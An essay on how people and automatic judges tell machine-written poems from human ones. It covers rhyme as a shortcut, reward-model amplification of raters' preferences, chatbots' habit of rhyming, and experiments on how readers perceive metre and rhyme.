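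The workers only had to say which poem a person wrote, and nobody asked them about metre. *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems* (2021), a survey of how researchers evaluate machine-written creative text, criticises evaluations that do not test exactly what the researchers modelled, and adds that abstract questions make it less clear why people answered as they did. Both criticisms apply to the crowd test, so Lau and colleagues had to infer workers' reasons from differences in accuracy.

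### The case for the authors' conclusion

The best defence of Lau and colleagues is that Hammond's ratings were too imprecise to rule out a real change in metre. One person rated thirty quatrains per version on a five-point scale, and given the margin of error, the full system's true advantage over LM\*\* could be as large as 0.52 points. If it were that large, the imaginary worker who judged only by metre would have been right 44% of the time against the full system and about 58% of the time against the version without the metre component. A test with several hundred judgements could well have detected such workers if they had been common. Lau and colleagues also wrote that lay readers "largely" ignore metre, which is consistent with readers making some use of it.

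Workers' accuracy on LM\*\*+RM was 53.2%, so they did not successfully use any metrical faults in its quatrains to identify the machine's work. This shows that they neglected metre only if the quatrains had audible faults, and the only evidence on whether they did is a set of ratings in which a plain language model outscored the human poets.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that workers used rhyme, but only weak evidence that they ignored metre. Thirty more ratings from Hammond, for quatrains by LM\*\*+RM, would have helped greatly to show whether there was any difference in metre for workers to notice.

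The evidence that workers neglected readability is stronger than the evidence that they neglected metre. Hammond's readability scores for human quatrains and for the full system are so far apart that a worker who shared Hammond's judgement and chose the more readable poem would almost always have been right, but workers were right 53.2% of the time. Benhardt and colleagues' advice to use expert judges is therefore still sound, even if the claim about metre they cited to support it is not.

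## How rhyme alone can raise a generator's score

Adding rhyme to Deep-speare's quatrains lowered the crowd's accuracy by 14 points. A simple formula gives the largest improvement rhyme alone could produce, and it can be checked against other experimenters' results.

### A judge who looks only for rhyme

A judge in a pair test might expect people's poems to rhyme and machines' poems not to. When only one of the two poems rhymes, this judge picks it as the human one. When both rhyme or neither does, the judge guesses. Let r be the share of human poems that rhyme and m the share of machine poems that do. Random pairing produces four cases.

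| Human poem | Machine poem | How often this happens | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rhymes | Does not rhyme | r(1 − m) | 1 |
| Does not rhyme | Rhymes | (1 − r)m | 0 |
| Rhymes | Rhymes | rm | 1/2 |
| Does not rhyme | Does not rhyme | (1 − r)(1 − m) | 1/2 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the rows gives the judge's accuracy:

accuracy = r(1 − m) + rm/2 + (1 − r)(1 − m)/2 = 1/2 + (r − m)/2

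Real judges would not follow the rule every time. If they follow it in a share w of their judgements and guess in the rest, then:

accuracy = w[1/2 + (r − m)/2] + (1 − w)/2 = 1/2 + w(r − m)/2

The same formula holds for a single-poem test with equal numbers of human and machine poems. A judge who calls every rhymed poem human and every other poem machine-made correctly labels a share r of the human poems and 1 − m of the machine poems. Averaging the two gives an accuracy of 1/2 + (r − m)/2.

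If 90% of human poems rhyme and judges use the rule 70% of the time, they would be right 81.5% of the time against a generator that never rhymes, 64% against one that rhymes half the time, and 50% against one that rhymes as often as people do. The formula doesn't account for sense, grammar or metre, so a generator could reduce judges' accuracy to 50% by writing gibberish that rhymes as often as human poems.

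If the machine rhymes more often than people do, judges' accuracy falls below 50%. In the same example, a generator that always rhymes would lower it to 46.5%, because judges would sometimes mistake an unrhymed human poem for the machine's. They could not discover that rhyme had become a sign of the machine unless the experimenter told them the right answers.

### The same generator with and without a filter

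Jhamtani and colleagues' experiment supports the view that readers use rhyme, and its results can also be used to check the formula. They had Deep-speare and their own program, RHYME-GAN, each write 10,000 quatrains with no rule about rhyme, then used a pronouncing dictionary to find those that rhymed AABB, ABAB or ABBA. Showing readers only these quatrains lowered their accuracy by 28 points for Deep-speare and by four for RHYME-GAN.

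Deep-speare itself was the same with and without the filter. Its 28-point improvement came from throwing away about 153 quatrains out of every 154.

Filtering also hid the fact that RHYME-GAN had learned to rhyme, while Deep-speare almost never rhymed unaided. Before filtering, readers were right about RHYME-GAN far less often than about Deep-speare, and the difference was statistically significant. After filtering, the difference was well within chance.

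Rejection sampling is a legitimate way to make poems. Human poets discard drafts too, and a reader who asks for a sonnet will want it to rhyme. But the score reflects the generator and the filter together, so crediting it to the generator alone overstates what the generator can do. Deep-speare's original score of 53.2% also depended partly on filtering, since the program redraws line endings until its own rhyme model accepts them. Reporting the number of discarded attempts next to the accuracy would show how much the filter contributed.

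### Checking the formula

Jhamtani and colleagues do not report how many of the human quatrains would pass their dictionary test, but they note that some depart from the three schemes. The test is strict. Shakespeare's Sonnet 18 would fail it in the first four lines, because *temperate* and *date* no longer sound alike. If r is 0.9, the result for unfiltered Deep-speare implies a w of about 0.70, which leads to these predictions:

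| Quatrains | Share that rhyme (m) | Predicted accuracy | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-speare, unfiltered | 0.0065 | 81.3% (used for the fit) | 81.3% |
| Deep-speare, filtered | 1 | 46.5% | 53.3% |
| RHYME-GAN, unfiltered | 0.27 | 72.1% | 60.0% |
| RHYME-GAN, filtered | 1 | 46.5% | 56.0% |

The formula does fairly well on Deep-speare, where it predicts that filtering will lower accuracy by 35 points and the actual fall was 28. It does badly on unfiltered RHYME-GAN, where it is off by 12 points. All four observed percentages correspond to whole numbers of answers out of 150, so each probably rests on 150 judgements. The margin of error on the 12-point gap would then be about nine points, so chance is unlikely to explain all of it. Changing r would not help much, because any value that can account for the 81.3% gives a prediction between 68% and 73%.

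Partial rhymes are a likely reason. The formula treats a quatrain as either rhymed or unrhymed, but a quatrain with one good rhyme and one failed rhyme may look rhymed to a reader. If the two rhymes in a RHYME-GAN quatrain succeed or fail independently, each must succeed about 52% of the time, since 0.52 × 0.52 is 0.27, and half of the quatrains would have exactly one good rhyme. The formula would predict 60.0% if readers saw 61% of the quatrains as rhymed. To reach that share, they would have to accept about two-thirds of those with one good rhyme, which seems plausible.

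RHYME-GAN may also write better lines. It predicted the words of unseen sonnets more accurately than Deep-speare, with a perplexity of about 54 against 80. But readers found filtered RHYME-GAN no harder to identify as machine-written than filtered Deep-speare, which suggests that better wording did not influence them much.

Alternatively, w may change from one test to the next. In Lau and colleagues' original experiment, workers were right 67.2% of the time about the version without rhyme or metre components. If that version rhymed as rarely as unfiltered Deep-speare, w was just under 0.4 for those workers, compared with 0.70 for Jhamtani and colleagues' readers. Both values probably overestimate how often people went by rhyme, because the fit treats every correct answer that was not a guess as due to rhyme, including those that came from noticing bad grammar.

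Both filtered scores, 53.3% and 56.0%, are higher than the predicted 46.5%, so something else may have helped readers when rhyme did not settle the question. The evidence for this is thin, because each score has a margin of error of about eight points. The prediction is within that margin for the lower score and only just outside it for the higher one.

### Choosing a generator by its score

A research team that compares two generators by discrimination accuracy will usually prefer the one with the lower figure. Suppose that 70% of judgements go by rhyme, the other 30% go by sense, and 90% of human poems rhyme. Generator A makes perfect sense but rhymes in only half of its quatrains. Judges who go by rhyme are right 70% of the time and those who go by sense 50% of the time, so overall accuracy is 64%. Generator B rhymes as often as people do, so judges who go by rhyme are right only 50% of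 the time, but it writes such nonsense that those who go by sense are right 90% of the time. Overall accuracy is 62%, so the team would choose B.

In the Deep-speare experiment, the full system easily beat LM\*\* in the crowd test, although Hammond rated it slightly less readable than LM\*\* and far less readable than human verse. A team guided by the crowd's score alone would have had little reason to work on readability. Lau and colleagues avoided this mistake because they also had Hammond's ratings, and they advised future researchers to look beyond form.

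One remedy is to reward a generator for matching human verse instead of for passing as human. Chen and colleagues measured how much each program's mix of rhyme schemes differed from the mix in human quatrains. On that measure, a program scores worse if it rhymes too much or too little, whereas excess rhyme raises its score in a pair test with judges who rely on rhyme.

Language models used as judges in place of a crowd can miss other faults. In *Capabilities and Evaluation Biases of Large Language Models in Classical Chinese Poetry* (2025), two scholars of classical Chinese poetry rated 150 poems by three language models, Qwen, DeepSeek and Gemma. The scholars marked Gemma down for breaking the form's rules of sound, but a group of language models scoring the same poems did not penalise those faults. The scholars clearly preferred Qwen, but the automatic scores for its poems did not correlate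 significantly with the scholars' scores on any of the five qualities rated.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) compared automatic judges with human choices between pieces of creative writing. On average, general language models agreed with people 53.9% of the time and specialised models trained to predict preferences agreed 58.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Agreement also varied greatly by genre. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro matched people's choices on 80.0% of the English poetry but only 34.8% of the scripts. High agreement on poetry is useful only if people chose for good reasons, because a model that copied a crowd's reliance on rhyme would also agree closely with that crowd.

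### Training a generator on a judge's answers

A judge's bias has a larger effect when developers use the judge's answers to train a generator. Jhamtani and colleagues trained RHYME-GAN, for example, with a discriminator, a network that estimates whether a quatrain is human or generated. They gave the discriminator only the last word of each line, so it could judge only rhyme. It converts the spelling of each word into a list of numbers, calculates how similar every pair of endings is, and classifies the resulting grid of similarities. The team trained the discriminator on real and generated quatrains, and at the same time trained the generator to produce quatrains that the discriminator would classify as human.

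The same generator needed 169.5 attempts to produce a correctly rhymed quatrain without the discriminator and 3.7 with it. Its ability to predict the words of unseen sonnets hardly changed, with a loss per word of 3.97 before and 3.98 after. For limericks, attempts fell from 500 to 4.7, while the loss went from 3.48 to 3.49. Training against a rhyme discriminator therefore improved the rhymes but changed little else in the writing.

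The team also trained the generator to predict real poems, which is partly why the rest of the verse did not get worse. The discriminator could not have penalised nonsense in the middle of a line. It compared generated quatrains with human ones throughout training, so it could have learned to treat perfect rhyme as a sign of machine writing if the generator had begun to rhyme too regularly.

Chatbot developers often use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which lacks this safeguard. Raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developers train a reward model to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. If raters prefer poems that rhyme, the chatbot can raise its score by rhyming more, even after it rhymes more often than human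 poets do.

Even a mild preference could have a large effect. Suppose that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, that it responds to nothing in a poem except rhyme, and that training reaches the best possible balance between reward and penalty. The standard theory then gives:

new odds of rhyming = old odds × (odds that raters prefer the rhymed poem)^(1/β)

Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a model rhymes in 10% of its poems, its odds of rhyming are 1 to 9. If raters prefer the rhymed poem 60% of the time, their odds are 1.5. With β at 0.1, a common setting, the model's new odds equal its old odds times the tenth power of the raters' odds, which is about 58. That gives new odds of about 6.4, so the model would rhyme in 86% of its poems.

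Reward models can also exaggerate what raters like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models on pairs of answers in which one had an added surface feature, such as vagueness, flattery or heavy structure. The models' preferences differed consistently from people's, and the models often favoured the altered answers more than people did. The gap was smallest for structure, at about 15%. The paper did not test rhyme, so it is unknown whether reward models exaggerate a taste for it.

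### The rhyming habit of chatbots

Chatbots rhyme a great deal. For *Does ChatGPT Have a Poetic Style?*, Walsh, Preus and Gronski (2024) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two of the models behind ChatGPT, for 5,760 poems in 24 forms and styles. They compared these with poems from the websites of the Poetry Foundation and the Academy of American Poets.

| | Human poems | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
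| Poems with at least one rhyme | 65.0% | 90.2% | 89.5% |
| Average share of lines that rhyme | 29.5% | 63.9% | 65.2% |
| Stanzas that are quatrains | 16.7% | 66.8% | 59.6% |

The mix of forms differed between the two collections. Sonnets, for example, made up 22% of the human sample and 4% of each model's. But the models also rhymed in forms that don't require it. Every aubade (a poem about dawn) and every pastoral they wrote contained a rhyme. When Walsh and colleagues asked GPT-4 for a limerick, which has five lines rhyming AABBA, it once wrote five quatrains rhyming AABB instead. They call rhymed quatrains in iambic metre the models' default mode, and found that the models sometimes used it even when the prompt asked for something else.

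With these figures, a judge who treated any rhyme as a sign of a human author would be right only 37.5% of the time. Below-chance scores for newer models therefore do not prove that their poems are better than human ones.

In *Cultural Collapse*, Heuser (2025) found the same habit in nine language models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama. When prompts did not mention form, the models rhymed 95% of the time on average. When prompts asked for unrhymed verse, they still rhymed 53% of the time, ranging from 25% for Llama to 88% for Gemini Pro. Heuser counted a poem as rhymed if at least four lines in ten rhymed, a stricter test than a single rhyme.

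The human poems in Heuser's comparison rhymed between 84% and 91% of the time for about three centuries, but only 4% of the time among postwar poets. How much rhyme helps a judge therefore depends on which human poems the experimenter chooses. With the older poems, a judge who always took the rhymed poem for the human one would be right slightly less than half the time. With the postwar poems, the same judge would be right about 4.5% of the time, and one who always took the unrhymed poem for the human one would be right about 95.5% of the time.

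A more recent study, *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (Matthews and Hamilton, 2026), examined the rhymes in 1.1 million poems from sixteen models that anyone can download. Every model could rhyme thousands of different words, but the most common 1% of its rhyming pairs accounted for between 31% and 50% of all its rhymes. The share was 12% in a collection of published human poems, but that collection had only 1,442 poems and a different mix of forms, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The study did not measure how closely the poems kept to their forms, and its results concern the variety of rhymes more than how often models rhyme.

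### Do raters' preferences cause the habit?

Raters could plausibly have taught chatbots to rhyme. Someone paid to compare poems quickly can check a rhyme at a glance, while judging free verse takes time and some experience. In *Do LLMs normalise or idealise?*, a blog post about Heuser's research, Rettberg (2026) suggests that chatbots learned what a poem is from underpaid non-experts who wanted to finish the job. Rettberg could not think of a good way to study how this affected rhyme and metre.

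The closest evidence is Heuser's comparison of two versions of Llama 3.1: the base model, which has only learned to predict text, and the version Meta trained further to follow instructions. Heuser gave both the first five lines of existing poems to complete, and removed completions that seemed memorized. For poems by postwar poets, the instruction-trained version rhymed about 60% of the time and the base model about 10%. Under the formula for RLHF, again with β at 0.1, raters would have needed to prefer the rhymed poem only 56% of the time to produce a shift that large.

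That calculation shows only that a weak preference would be enough. The comparison cannot separate the effect of raters' choices from that of the rest of the later training, because Meta combined training on preferences with example answers to imitate and rejection sampling. The example answers could have contained many rhymed poems even if no rater ever favoured one. The prompt may also have affected the two versions differently, since a base model continues the text it is given, while an instruction-trained model responds to the prompt as a request for a poem.

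A rival explanation is that most of the verse in the models' initial training data rhymed. Heuser tested this and found that poems that appeared in training data, or that models had memorized, did not rhyme noticeably more often than others. In the discussion that Rettberg describes, the fan fiction scholar Marianne Gunderson objected that Heuser had looked only at published poems. The internet also holds much amateur verse, which may rhyme more. Such verse could explain why models associate poems with rhyme, but it doesn't easily explain the gap between the two versions of Llama, which had the same initial training.

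In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) had online workers make 720 comparisons between four-line poems by a base version of Llama 3.1 and by two versions with further training. Different workers judged which poem was more original, which was more pleasant and which they preferred. Preference correlated with pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but not with originality (−0.08). The base model wrote the most original poem on each of the four topics, yet its poems had a median rank of only 10.5 out of 15 for preference.

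West and Potts did not measure rhyme, but the three poems about coffee that they print suggest it may have influenced workers' preferences. The two from models with further training rhyme AABB, with pairs such as *air* and *care*, while the one from the base model rhymes only in its last two lines, on *insane* and *brain*. Three poems are too few to show whether workers preferred the fuller rhyming or simply preferred a "soothing friend" to a poem about neurotransmitters.

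An earlier case shows how easily people can blame the wrong stage of training. *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, originally named RLHF in its title as the cause of one OpenAI model's repetitive answers. Conjecture changed the title after learning from several sources that OpenAI had not used RLHF on that model.

A direct test would train two copies of one base model, one on raters' choices that usually favoured rhymed poems and the other on choices that favoured them half the time. If only the first copy began to rhyme constantly, that would show that raters' preferences are enough to cause the habit. None of these researchers ran such a test or counted how often the raters whose choices trained a chatbot picked the rhymed poem, so the link from raters to rhyme remains a reasonable guess.

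## What untrained listeners and readers notice in verse

A pair test cannot distinguish judges who cannot hear metre from judges who hear it but give it no weight. The difference matters for Lau and colleagues' claim that lay readers ignore metre, because people can only ignore what they perceive. Psychologists have studied what people perceive by breaking the metre or rhyme of a poem and recording how untrained listeners and readers respond.

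### One stanza in four versions

In *Aesthetic and Emotional Effects of Meter and Rhyme in Poetry*, Obermeier, Menninghaus and colleagues (2013) started with 100 four-line stanzas of nineteenth- and early twentieth-century German verse. They rewrote each to produce versions with both metre and rhyme, with only one of the two, and with neither. The table shows the first and third lines of a stanza by Clemens Brentano, which rhyme in the original. The lines mean roughly "Sweet pleading, gentle longing" and "Through the night that has enfolded me".

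| Version | Line 1 | Line 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Metre and rhyme | Holdes Bitten, mild Verlangen | Durch die Nacht, die mich umfangen |
| Metre only | Holdes Bitten, mild Begehren | Durch die Nacht, die mich umfangen |
| Rhyme only | Holdes Bitten, mildes Verlangen | Durch die Dunkelheit, die mich umfangen |
| Neither | Holdes Bitten, mildes Begehren | Durch die Dunkelheit, die mich umfangen |

Replacing *Verlangen* with *Begehren*, which means nearly the same, removes the rhyme. The team broke the metre by adding one or two syllables to each line. Changing *mild* to *mildes*, for example, puts two unstressed syllables side by side. They also made a nonsense copy of every version by keeping the vowels and changing the consonants, so Brentano's first line became "horbef dickel, lirg selmanem".

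Before the main experiment, forty German speakers rated the rhythm of some of the rhyming stanzas from 1 (very irregular) to 5 (very regular). Judging by the published statistics, they scored the metrical versions about 1.2 points higher than the unmetrical ones. The team then kept the sixty stanzas with the largest differences between the two versions. The Deep-speare experiment had no comparable manipulation check.

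In the main experiment, seventeen listeners without expertise in poetry heard a professional actor read all the versions. They rated each stanza from 1 to 5 on scales that included how much they liked it and how strongly it affected them. Rhyme and metre each raised both of these ratings. The table gives the average increase, calculated from the published statistics, and partial eta squared, the effect size that Obermeier and colleagues report. Partial eta squared runs from 0 to 1 and compares the effect of a feature with how much listeners differed in their response to it.

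| Rating | Increase from rhyme | Increase from metre | Effect size for rhyme | Effect size for metre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liking | 0.41 points | 0.21 points | 0.452 | 0.525 |
| Intensity | 0.23 points | 0.17 points | 0.488 | 0.443 |

Rhyme changed the average liking rating about twice as much as metre did. Metre still had the larger effect size because listeners responded to it in much the same way, while some cared a great deal about rhyme and others hardly at all. A prediction of how much an average listener would like a stanza should therefore give rhyme more weight, but not ignore metre.

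Listeners liked the nonsense stanzas about as well as the real ones, and Obermeier and colleagues concluded that the appeal of a stanza's form does not depend on its meaning. The design may have exaggerated the similarity, because listeners rated the nonsense and real stanzas in separate sessions and may have compared nonsense only with other nonsense.

The experiment shows that untrained people can hear metre and enjoy it, but under conditions that made it easy to notice. An actor supplied the stresses, which a silent reader has to work out. Listeners were told to consider rhythm when rating how much they liked a stanza, and they heard stanzas of the same type in groups of six. Extra syllables also make a line longer, so some listeners may have noticed its length. With *Dunkelheit*, Brentano's third line still alternates regularly but has five beats instead of the original four.

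Obermeier and colleagues suggest that four lines may be too few for metre to take full effect, which would also apply to the quatrains in the Deep-speare test. The seventeen listeners were not asked who had written the verse, so the results concern liking and not judgements of authorship.

### Limericks with a broken ending

*Listening to Limericks* (Scheepers, Mohr and colleagues, 2013) compared broken metre with other faults, using recordings of 25 limericks, each with one correct ending and four faulty ones. In one, the last line has to rhyme with *Calcutta* and *stutter*. Twenty students with no special knowledge of poetry rated how wrong each limerick sounded, from 1 (perfectly fine) to 7 (highly anomalous).

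| Fault | End of the last line | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | and the butter | 1.9 |
| Metre | and also butter | 3.9 |
| Meaning | and the gutter | 4.1 |
| Grammar | some and butter | 4.6 |
| Rhyme | and the biscuits | 5.9 |

Students noticed something was wrong when a limerick had one syllable too many or too few, but a missing rhyme bothered them far more. In a separate experiment, forty other students listened to the limericks while a camera measured their pupils, which widen involuntarily with mental effort or emotion. Their pupils widened reliably only when a rhyme was broken.

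How bad a fault sounded did not fully explain whether listeners' pupils widened. Scheepers and colleagues found that even the six mildest rhyme faults widened them, while the six endings that raters had found most anomalous among those without a rhyme fault did not. The researchers suggest that a missing rhyme provokes an emotional reaction beyond the recognition of an error.

These results fit the idea that lay people perceive metre but give it less weight than rhyme. Limericks are an extreme case, though, because everyone who knows the form expects the last rhyme. A missing rhyme in a sonnet may surprise readers less.

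### Metre in silent reading

The crowd workers who judged Deep-speare read its quatrains on a screen, so it matters whether people hear metre when they read silently. Several studies suggest that they do. Readers seem to attend to stress even outside poetry experiments. In *Is the Prosodic Structure of Texts Reflected in Silent Reading?*, people reading English and Croatian looked at stressed syllables for longer than the number of those syllables would predict.

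The clearest evidence from verse is in *Rhythmic subvocalization* (Beck and Konieczny, 2021), an eye-tracking study of 38 German speakers silently reading rhymed, metrical poems. Some line endings had an extra syllable or two that broke the metre, some failed to rhyme, and some had both faults. When the poems were laid out in lines, readers spent about 32% longer on their first look at a word that broke the metre, and about 40% longer on it in total. These percentages are converted from the published estimates, which account for word length and frequency.

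A broken rhyme on its own did not slow readers down in this layout. Their eyes tended to return to the word it should have rhymed with, although this result narrowly missed statistical significance. When the researchers printed the same poems as prose, broken metre no longer slowed reading, but broken rhymes seemed to slow it slightly.

Metre affected reading time more than rhyme did, but rhyme had the stronger effect on pupil size when people listened to limericks. Beck and Konieczny suggest that silent readers can check metre from a few neighbouring words, but have to remember a rhyme across two lines. They also point out that pupil size may reflect emotion more than the effort of reading.

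Their readers may have been more interested in verse than the average crowd worker, since the team recruited partly through art associations, a literature centre and a university of music. Each type of fault always came at the same point in the poem, so its position may have affected the results. A reader who slows down at an awkward word may not remember it when asked who wrote the poem.

Brain recordings also suggest that readers form expectations about stress. In *Event-Related Potential Evidence of Implicit Metric Structure during Silent Reading*, Breen, Fitzroy and Oraa Ali (2019) used words such as *permit*, which is stressed on the first syllable as a noun and on the second as a verb. One couplet reads "There once was an old man named Britt / who hunted without a permit". The rhythm calls for *perMIT*, but the grammar requires the noun, *PERmit*.

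Eighteen students read 160 couplets, half of them with the wrong stress, while electrodes on the scalp recorded their brain activity. Their brains responded differently to wrongly and correctly stressed words within about four-tenths of a second. A later response that often appears when people have been asked to judge metre was absent. Breen and colleagues take this to mean that the students detected the faults automatically without becoming aware of them, but acknowledge that the experiment may have been too small to pick up the later response.

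The couplets do not isolate metre completely. *Britt* rhymes with *perMIT* but not, strictly, with *PERmit*, so some of the brain's response may have been to the imperfect rhyme.

Silent readers also rate metrical poems more highly, at least when the poems rhyme. Menninghaus and Wallot (2021), in *What the eyes reveal about (reading) poetry*, gave forty people ten German poems, each in the same four versions that Obermeier and colleagues had used. Their English example of the method is a William Blake poem, in which changing "weary of time" to "weary of the time" disturbs the metre and changing "clime" to "place" removes a rhyme. Readers rated how beautiful, moving and melodious each version was, and the researchers combined the ratings into one score.

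The original poems, which had both rhyme and metre, scored highest, so metre raised the scores of poems that rhymed. Among the unrhymed versions, those with metre did not score significantly higher than those without it. Menninghaus and Wallot suggest that German readers rarely encounter verse that has metre but no rhyme. English readers, who may know blank verse from Shakespeare's plays, could respond differently.

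Lau and colleagues did not test metre without rhyme, but Menninghaus and Wallot's German ratings show no sign that metre matters more to readers when rhyme is absent. Metre made a difference to their readers in the rhymed versions, and both versions that Lau and colleagues compared rhymed. However, Menninghaus and Wallot's readers saw all four versions of each poem one after another, which would have made the changes much easier to notice than in a test with unrelated quatrains.

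### Detecting form without knowing it

People may also respond to a poem's form even when they can't use it to judge the poem. Vaughan-Evans, Trefor and colleagues (2016), in *Implicit Detection of Poetic Harmony by the Naïve Brain*, tested this with *cynghanedd*, a traditional Welsh form in which the two halves of a line must repeat the same consonants in order and follow a set stress pattern. In "Y geiriau brwd ger y bryn", the second half repeats the sounds *g*, *r* and *br* from the first.

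Twenty-five fluent Welsh speakers who did not know the verse's consonant and stress rules read 144 lines. A quarter of the lines were correct, and the rest ended in a word that broke one or both rules. After each line, readers pressed a button to indicate whether it sounded good. Meanwhile, electrodes recorded the P3b, a brain response that typically appears when someone recognises a target they have been looking for.

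The P3b was larger for correct lines than for any type of faulty line, averaging 5.9 microvolts against 4.9 to 5.0. The readers' answers distinguished correct lines from faulty ones much less clearly. They called 65% of the correct lines good, but also 63% of the lines that broke both rules. They approved fewer of the lines that broke only one rule, 58% when it was the consonant rule and 55% when it was the stress rule, which is hard to explain if they were judging by the rules at all.

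Vaughan-Evans and colleagues conclude that readers detected the form unconsciously. Their final task suggests that readers could also use some of this knowledge consciously. When readers ranked the four versions of each line at leisure, they put the correct one in the top two 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They put it first only 28% of the time, not significantly better than the 25% expected by chance.

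The experiment is only indirect evidence about metre, because the brain response appeared only when a line obeyed both rules, and a correct stress pattern alone made no measurable difference. It does show that a reader's brain can register a distinction that a quick yes-or-no answer misses. A pair test records only the final choice, so it could miss such a distinction too.

These studies suggest that lay people can perceive metre. They notice when it breaks, whether listening or reading, and tend to prefer verse that keeps it. But the researchers chose faults that would be easy to detect, and the poems shown to workers in the Deep-speare test may not have differed as noticeably in metre.

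### Why a judge might stop at rhyme

Even a judge who hears metre may find rhyme much easier to judge. Checking the rhymes in a pair of quatrains requires comparing only the eight line-end words, whereas the metre has to be checked by sounding out about eighty syllables. The extra effort would hardly be worthwhile for a crowd worker earning a cent per pair.

Rhyme also has an everyday name that children can use. Many adults who sense that a line is awkward could not say that it has an extra unstressed syllable, so they might attribute the awkwardness to their own reading or to an old-fashioned pronunciation.

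Finally, a judge has to decide what the feature indicates about the author. Good poets break their metre on purpose, so an irregular line could indicate either a clumsy machine or a skilled human. Perfectly regular metre might even seem mechanical. A lay judge could therefore hear the metre clearly, enjoy it, and still not know which poem it counts in favour of.

### Two explanations of the shortcut

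Take-the-best, a rule Gerd Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein described in 1996, is one of two general explanations psychologists have proposed for why people rely on one easy feature. A person choosing between two options starts with the cue they consider most reliable. If it favours one option, they choose that option and stop. If it doesn't, they move to the next cue, and they guess if no cue favours either option.

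Gigerenzer and Goldstein's main example was deciding which of two German cities has more inhabitants. Someone who knows that only one of them is the national capital can choose it on that basis alone. In their computer simulations, deciding by a single cue in this way did about as well as weighing all the cues together. Relying on one reason can therefore be sensible if the reason is a good one.

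The other explanation is attribute substitution, which Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick described in 2002. When a question is hard, people may answer an easier one instead, often without realising it. In one of their examples, a survey asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had been on in the past month. The answers were almost unrelated when the happiness question came first, but strongly correlated when the dating question did. Students who had just thought about their love lives seem to have used them to judge how happy they were.

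A judge asked which poem a person wrote might similarly decide by asking which one they like more or which one sounds more like a poem. Rhyme and metre would then matter because they contribute to a general impression. If judges choose the poem they like more, the two explanations predict different choices for some pairs.

| Pair of poems | Take-the-best, starting with rhyme | Substituting liking |
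|---|---|---|
| Only one rhymes, otherwise similar | The rhymed poem | The rhymed poem |
| Both rhyme equally well, only one is metrical | Depends on the next cue | The metrical poem, by a small margin |
| One rhymes, the other is metrical and much better written | The rhymed poem | The better-written poem, if its merits outweigh the rhyme |

In Obermeier and colleagues' ratings, rhyme added 0.41 points to liking and metre added 0.21. These figures suggest that readers would prefer a metrical poem without rhyme to a rhymed poem without metre only if its other qualities gave it an advantage of more than about 0.20 points. If readers instead used take-the-best, with rhyme as the first cue, they would choose the rhymed poem even if the other were better in metre, imagery and sense.

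The explanations also differ on what would happen if judges learned that chatbots rhyme more than modern poets do. Judges using take-the-best could reverse the rule and choose the unrhymed poem, while those going by which poem they liked would have to notice that they were doing so before they could correct for it.

None of the verse experiments described so far separates these explanations. Jhamtani and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 28 points after filtering for rhyme, but the rhymed quatrains could have either removed the judges' main cue or made the machine's poems more pleasant.

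The Deep-speare result fits poorly with the full take-the-best account. When both quatrains rhymed, workers should have moved on to another cue, such as sense, which would usually have identified the human poem. Their near-chance accuracy suggests that few used it. Attribute substitution could explain the result more simply if lay readers' liking depends mostly on form, as the ratings of nonsense stanzas suggest. But those ratings came from seventeen people listening to an actor, and Lau and colleagues did not ask the workers which quatrain they liked.

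## What readers go by when machines write fluent rhymed verse

Chatbots rhyme more often than human poets do, so readers who take rhyme as a sign of a human author will now tend to be wrong. Several researchers who tested readers on chatbot verse also asked them what they thought of each poem, and the results give some idea of how much rhyme still matters to readers and what else they go by.

### ChatGPT against ten poets

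The largest of these tests, which Porter and Machery (2024) describe in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, had 1,634 readers. It followed up *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou* (Köbis and Mossink, 2020), which tested readers on verse by GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. Readers in the earlier study could tell human poems from GPT-2 poems picked at random, but not from those a person had picked as the best. They also rated the human poems more highly, whether or not they knew who had written them.

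Porter and Machery chose five poems by each of ten English-language poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to the contemporary American Dorothea Lasky, avoiding each poet's most popular work. They then asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in the style of each poet and kept the first five for each, without selecting for quality.

Each reader judged ten poems linked to one named poet, five genuine and five machine-written imitations. Readers were right in 46.6% of 16,340 judgements. This is slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, but with so many judgements the difference is far too large to be chance. Readers scored below 50% because they called the machine's poems human more often than they did the real ones.

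However, readers hardly agreed with each other. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, was only 0.005. Porter and Machery concluded that readers were partly guessing but must also have shared some mistaken rule of thumb.

Rhyme was an obvious candidate for the cue readers used. In this collection, 89% of the machine poems rhymed in every line, compared with 40% of the human ones. A judge who called every fully rhymed poem human and the rest machine-written would have been right 25.5% of the time. Reversing the rule would have raised that to 74.5%.

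### A small effect of rhyme

Porter and Machery modelled how five features of a poem changed the odds that a reader would call it human: its number of words, its number of lines, whether every line rhymed, whether it consisted entirely of quatrains, and whether it used the first person. If every line rhymed, the odds of a "human" answer rose by about 23%. That would raise a 50% chance of a "human" answer to 55%.

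The result for rhyme fell short of the study's own standard of evidence. Porter and Machery had decided in advance to treat a result as significant only if its p-value was below 0.005, and to call anything between 0.005 and 0.05 "suggestive". The p-value for rhyme was 0.016. The 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published standard error, runs from a 4% to a 46% increase in the odds. Longer poems had a similar advantage, which was also only suggestive.

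The five features partly accounted for readers' tendency to call machine-written poems human more often than poems by people. In this kind of model, a negative coefficient for human authorship means that readers were less likely to call a poem human if a person had written it. The coefficient was −0.277 without the features and −0.185 with them, a reduction of one third. The fitted effect of rhyme is about the right size to explain this reduction. If rhyme alone had influenced readers, to the extent the model estimates, their accuracy would have been 48.7%, a little over a third of the way from chance (50%) to the observed 46.6%.

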